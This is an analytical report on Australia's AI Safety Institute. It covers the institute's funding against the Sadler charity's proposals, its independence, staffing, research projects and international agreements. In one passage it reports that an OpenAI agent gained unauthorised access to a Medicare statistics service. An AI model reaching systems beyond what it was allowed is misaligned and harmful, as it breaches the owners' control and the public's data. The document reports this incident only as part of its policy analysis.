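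Sadler may well have shared these concerns, but he attached no conditions in his quoted remarks. He led a campaign that had just won one of its two demands, and he had reason to be gracious to the ministers he still hoped to persuade on the other. The campaign said it would keep arguing for regulation of high-risk AI.

Sadler's account of why the government announced the institute is plausible but incomplete. The Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering had also asked for one, and the government would have heard from big business even without the open letter.

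The Opposition criticised the government but did not object to the institute. Williams (2025), in *'Bravo': Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*, quoted the Coalition's industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, as saying the announcement "does not make up for Labor's dithering". Hawke accused the government of sending mixed messages, citing Husic's continued support for an AI Act, and warned that AI policy must not become a "trojan horse" for union interference in workplaces. The Australian Council of Trade Unions welcomed the institute as a first step towards making AI models, including foreign ones, comply with Australian law.

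### The National AI Plan drops the guardrails

The government's National AI Plan, released on 2 December, kept the institute but dropped the mandatory guardrails. Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* reported that Labor had rejected the standalone AI law Husic had pushed for.

Under *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's chapter on safety, existing laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI, and each regulator stays responsible for its own field. The institute would look at "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how developers build them, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses an AI system. The Australian Government promised to intervene if more regulation proved necessary.

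At the launch, a journalist asked Ayres whether existing law could cope now that the guardrails were gone. According to the Australian Government's *Doorstop to announce the National Artificial Intelligence Plan, Sydney*, he replied that the National AI Centre had issued voluntary guardrails and that the new institute would monitor how firms adopted them. Asked about algorithms that promote extremism, he again pointed to the institute. He defended the wider approach by saying that Australian law already applied to AI and that agencies should be clearly accountable for enforcing it.

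So the institute became part of the government's answer to people who asked why there was no Act. Sadler's April article had explained why this might happen, since an institute avoided the trade dispute that an Act risked. But there is no direct evidence that American pressure decided the matter. The plan mentions a technology deal that Australia had agreed to develop with the United States, but ministers justified their choice by citing the strength of existing law.

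Experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025) were divided. Joseph Davis, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, welcomed the institute but thought the plan "weakest in its treatment of both known and emerging risks". Javaan Chahl of the University of South Australia supported the government, arguing that a legal definition of AI would be almost impossible to write without catching ordinary software. That is a problem for a law on high-risk AI in general, but it would matter less for one aimed at the few companies that build frontier models.

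Sadler does not seem to have commented publicly on Australia's decision to set up an institute instead of guardrails. His charity had asked for both in its August submission, with a different role for each, which suggests he would have been disappointed.

The government changed course within a year. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that on 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised legislation for frontier AI companies and a regulator that could impose large penalties. If parliament passes the law, companies will have to maintain security controls, report incidents quickly and let independent evaluators test their models. The institute announced in 2025 had no power to require such testing.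 White adds in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that companies will also have to keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks, a requirement Good Ancestors had asked for in August 2025.

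## The institute in 2026 compared with what Sadler asked for

By mid-July 2026 the Australian institute had a head and a small team, and had started its first testing work. Sadler had proposed most of its tasks, but its budget was slightly below the minimum he had asked for, and it answered to the same minister as the body that promotes AI.

### The budget

The government gave the institute A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. Good Ancestors had asked Treasury for A$8–50 million a year, so the funding is about 7% below the bottom of that range.

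Dudley-Nicholson writes in *AI on a budget* that the institute got only A$3.5 million in its first financial year and spent most of it setting up. That leaves about A$8.8 million a year for the next three years, a little above the charity's minimum. From 2029–30 the Australian Government plans to provide A$7.9 million a year with no end date. Permanent funding should make it easier to keep specialists, though inflation will have reduced its value by then.

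The other institutes for which budgets are available in Australian dollars all get more:

| Institute | Reported budget | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A$120 million a year | A$120 million |
| Singapore | about A$11 million a year | A$11 million |
| Canada | A$50 million over five years | A$10 million |
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | A$7.5 million |

The British and Canadian figures come from Dudley-Nicholson, and the Singaporean figure comes from Weatherall (2026), *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*. Weatherall also puts Britain's allocation in its 2025 spending review at about A$460 million, or nearly four years' funding at the rate in the table.

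Australia's spending compares better per resident, at slightly more than Canada's and about a sixth of Britain's. But total spending matters more, because testing a frontier model costs about as much in a small country as in a large one. Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, says all these budgets look insignificant beside the US$19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025.

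Sadler's minimum may have been too low. In late 2025 Good Ancestors surveyed 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy. More than half said they would not take a job at the institute if it had less than A$10 million a year, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026).

### Calls for more money

At a Senate estimates hearing, where senators question ministers about spending, Senator David Pocock asked why the institute would get so much less funding than its British and Canadian counterparts. Pocock, who had supported an institute since the 2024 inquiry, said the government was "really out of step with most Australians" on AI.

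Industry Minister Tim Ayres replied that the institute had received "substantial investment" and would improve over time. He said Britain and Canada had also put their institutes inside government departments. This comparison was fair on structure but did not cover funding. The funding gap with Canada is only about A$2.5 million a year, so Ayres could have defended it more easily than the gap with Britain.

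In April, the independent MP Kate Chaney called for up to A$100 million a year, twice the top of Sadler's range, in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), which the website Pearls and Irritations published in full. She wrote that the British institute received 16 times as much funding as Australia's, and that developers gave it early access to new models because of this. The British institute had been able to test Mythos, an Anthropic model that she described as a major threat to cyber security, but Australia had not.

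In June, a British minister confirmed the access, telling the House of Lords that the institute was among "only a handful of organisations" to see both Mythos and a later Anthropic model, Fable, before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Chaney is probably right that developers prefer to show unreleased models to testers who can find faults in them, and such testers are expensive. But the British institute also started more than two years earlier than Australia's, and its large budget did not prevent the interruption to its access in September 2026. With A$100 million a year, Australia could run much better tests, but it would still need permission from the companies, and perhaps from Washington, to run them before release.

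Her economic case resembled the one in Good Ancestors' submission to Treasury. Both had the weakness of comparing the institute's cost with the value of AI as a whole. She also argued that regulators without expert advice might be too cautious and "inadvertently crush a huge industry". That argument could win over people who dislike regulation, but it is in tension with Sadler's campaign, which also wanted an AI Act.

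The 2026–27 budget does not seem to have increased the funding. In July, Weatherall still put it at A$29.4 million over four years, slightly below the official figure. She reported strong support for a much larger budget at that month's AI Safety Forum in Sydney.

### Independence and staff

Sadler wanted the institute kept separate from the National AI Centre. The government did create a separate team, but the institute's *About us* page describes a close partnership in which the centre turns the institute's findings into practical guidance for businesses.

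This is a sensible way to get the findings used, and it does not put the centre in charge of judging safety. The greater risk is that the minister responsible for both the institute and the centre might prefer to keep quiet about a serious fault in a widely used product. The institute's account of its work includes no guarantee that it could publish its findings anyway.

The pressure to promote AI extends beyond one minister. In *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, Middleton (2026) reports that every public service department has a chief AI officer and "AI champions" to encourage the use of AI. Assistant Minister Andrew Charlton told her that safety and economic opportunity depend on each other: "We'll succeed in both or succeed in neither." Good Ancestors had made much the same argument to Treasury.

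The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out its plans for the institute in *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a briefing for Ayres completed the day before the announcement and later released with redactions. The department would hire through the public service's normal procedures, and staff would follow the service's rules on security and conflicts of interest. The department was already doing some of the work, including monitoring AI risks and dealing with foreign institutes. It expected hiring and buying computer systems to take several months. It planned to recruit technical experts first and to have in-house testing of frontier AI working by 30 April 2026.

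Conflict-of-interest rules are valuable because an evaluator who owns shares in an AI company has a reason to judge its models leniently. But public service procedures may also deter the people the institute most needs. In Good Ancestors' survey, 90% of respondents said an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal breaker.

The department may have missed its April deadline. In May, its spokesperson said only that the institute would be "operational soon", according to the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's ABC News (2026). In July, Charlton said in *AI Safety Forum* that the institute was testing frontier models "with technical partners" in its first month of operations, so it is unclear how much the institute could do on its own.

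Kate Conroy became the institute's first head in May. The government did not announce her appointment, which became public when two unnamed sources told ABC News. Pocock later asked Ayres why the government had not announced it. Conroy is a philosopher who has spent much of her career on the ethics of military and government AI. She was chief scientist at a defence research centre for autonomous systems and co-wrote a framework for governments' use of AI that became the national standard in 2024. She also helped the Royal Australian Air Force introduce its first AI system to run live on an aircraft. She remains the air force's lead of responsible AI, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute*.

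Conroy's experience is mostly in helping organisations use AI responsibly, which suits the institute's work with regulators better than its testing of new models. She is not quite the frontier specialist, known in Silicon Valley, that Michael Noetel had hoped for in November 2025. Her defence work is closer to Sadler's concerns because it deals with how people keep control of machines that can act on their own.

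Later hires brought more technical experience. Charlton said in July that the team included people who had worked at Britain's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. Professor Paul Salmon was to join that month as safety science research lead. Public service conditions and a small budget had evidently not deterred every specialist, though Charlton did not say how many the institute had.

### Catastrophic risks or everyday harms

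The institute's three goals are to test new AI models and applications, help regulators and agencies respond to emerging risks and harms, and shape AI development and international rules in Australia's interests.

Sadler's charity had also told the Senate that an institute should have three functions. Two of them, testing and international work, are on the government's list of goals. The third was research on the safety of frontier AI. The institute does this research, but the government listed support for regulators as a goal instead. This widened the institute's job, because regulators deal with problems ranging from unsafe medical devices to unfair welfare decisions.

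Most of the professionals in Good Ancestors' survey (58.2%) also wanted a broad institute, covering both catastrophic risks, such as loss of control, and broader problems, such as privacy and bias. Another 30.6% wanted it to cover only catastrophic risks, and 11.2% only the broader problems.

Cyber Daily did not report how Good Ancestors recruited the respondents. If the charity mainly asked its own contacts, the sample probably contains too many people who worry about catastrophe, and the percentages cannot represent Australian AI experts in general. Fewer than a third of respondents wanted an institute devoted to catastrophe alone, which would be notable even in such a sample.

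Weatherall argues for attention to present harms. Australians already face AI-assisted scams, cloned voices, apps that make fake nude images of real people, and chatbots that have isolated teenagers. Nobody has to forecast these harms, and many of the victims need help now. Conroy told the July forum that the institute would deal with both immediate and frontier harms and pay attention to those that affect the most vulnerable people.

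Doing both on A$7.5 million a year is difficult. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ABC News that "the big challenge" for the institute was to give meaningful advice with the funding it had.

In September 2025, Good Ancestors gave a reason to put frontier AI first in *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps*, published in The Strategist. The article argued that the medicines regulator could deal with AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft, but nobody was responsible for general-purpose AI. In the charity's earlier survey of 64 experts, the top priority was the danger that AI would make it easier to carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. The experts put the chance of this causing at least moderate harm in Australia within five years at 40–50%.

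The government has since given much of the work on everyday harms to other ministers. In *AI Consumer safety priorities*, Rowland, Wells and colleagues listed plans for a legal duty of care on AI companies, privacy reform, safer use of AI at work, and a review of consumer law. This strengthens the argument for focusing the institute on frontier models, because it could add only a little to the work of several established regulators, while few other public bodies in Australia could test a new model. The institute could still help a regulator when a problem depends on how a model works, such as when a chatbot's safeguards fail in long conversations.

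The institute's early work focuses more on frontier risks. Charlton said that neither kind of harm should "crowd out the other", but he spent most of his speech on frontier risks, and both research projects he described concern them.

### Testing and research so far

The institute and the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, developed a framework for understanding the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. Charlton gave the example of a city where every business uses agents to negotiate contracts and manage deliveries. Even if each agent follows its own rules, the overall result could be harmful, much as a city full of careful drivers still gets traffic jams. A malicious instruction that fools one agent might also spread to others. Charlton described the project as still under way in July, while Rowland and colleagues described it as finished in their joint release.

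CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, leads the second project, on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The researchers are looking for ways to supervise and check highly capable systems at scale. Charlton expected results before the end of 2026.

As of early December, the institute does not appear to have published any findings from its own tests of frontier models, and no results from the CSIRO project seem to be public. Outsiders cannot yet judge how thorough the testing is, because Charlton did not name the models or developers involved and was promoting his own government's work. There can be good reasons for secrecy, especially when a test involves weapons or hacking.

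### The international role

In an April 2025 article in The Strategist, Sadler said an institute would give Australia "a seat at the table" and make it less dependent on other countries for technical knowledge. So far Australia has done better at gaining a seat than at reducing its dependence.

The institute signed agreements with Britain and Canada in May 2026. The British agreement covers sharing information on new capabilities and risks, joint research on testing, and support for international work on evaluation. Australia was already part of the international network before it set up the institute, and has contributed to several of the network's joint tests. These examined how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents create risks such as data leaks and fraud.

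Charlton said the experience of the British institute's early years would "flow directly into ours". Borrowing British methods saves a new institute time and money but makes it rely on an ally for expertise. If Washington again interrupted British access to American models, Australia could also lose what it learns about them through Britain.

The institute says it has memorandums of understanding with frontier AI companies. Its public description does not name the companies or mention any right to test models before release. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, wants Australia to attract the computing power used to train models (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). That might give the country more bargaining power, because a company that trains its models there would have more to lose from a dispute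 with the government.

There has been little visible progress on one of Sadler's later requests. In its 2025 white paper, Good Ancestors asked for the institute to help regional partners, but the institute's stated goals do not mention the region, and the two national agreements Charlton described were with Britain and Canada.

### What Good Ancestors has said since January 2026

Sadler has said very little publicly about the institute since January 2026, so there is no good record of whether he thinks it is working. Apart from the survey, the main contribution from his charity, Good Ancestors, was its April submission, *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026). The submission was about proposed powers to restrict risky suppliers to critical infrastructure, such as energy and water systems, but it also identified an obstacle to the institute's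 testing.

Telecommunications equipment comes with specifications that a tester can check it against, but AI models have no standard equivalent. The charity argued that unless developers publish claims about a model's abilities and safety, there is "no defined test" for the institute to repeat or verify. It therefore again called for mandatory disclosure.

This is slightly overstated. A tester doesn't need a statement from the developer to find out whether a model helps with hacking, and Britain's institute did this with Chinese open-weight models without one. Disclosure is more important for checking whether a company's safeguards work as described. It also helps a small team decide where to look, which matters given the Australian institute's budget.

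The charity also wanted the government to collect reports of AI failures and near-misses. It suggested that reporting could be voluntary at first and become mandatory later. OpenAI did not tell the government about the June breach of the Medicare statistics service until September, when it wrote to a general email address that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A voluntary scheme might have achieved little in this case, because it could have given OpenAI a better address but would not have legally required the company to write sooner.

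The law that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised in November would make such reports compulsory and require independent assessment of frontier models. Initial reports about the law did not specify who would carry out the assessments. If the institute gets that job, it will need far more than A$7.5 million a year to do it well.
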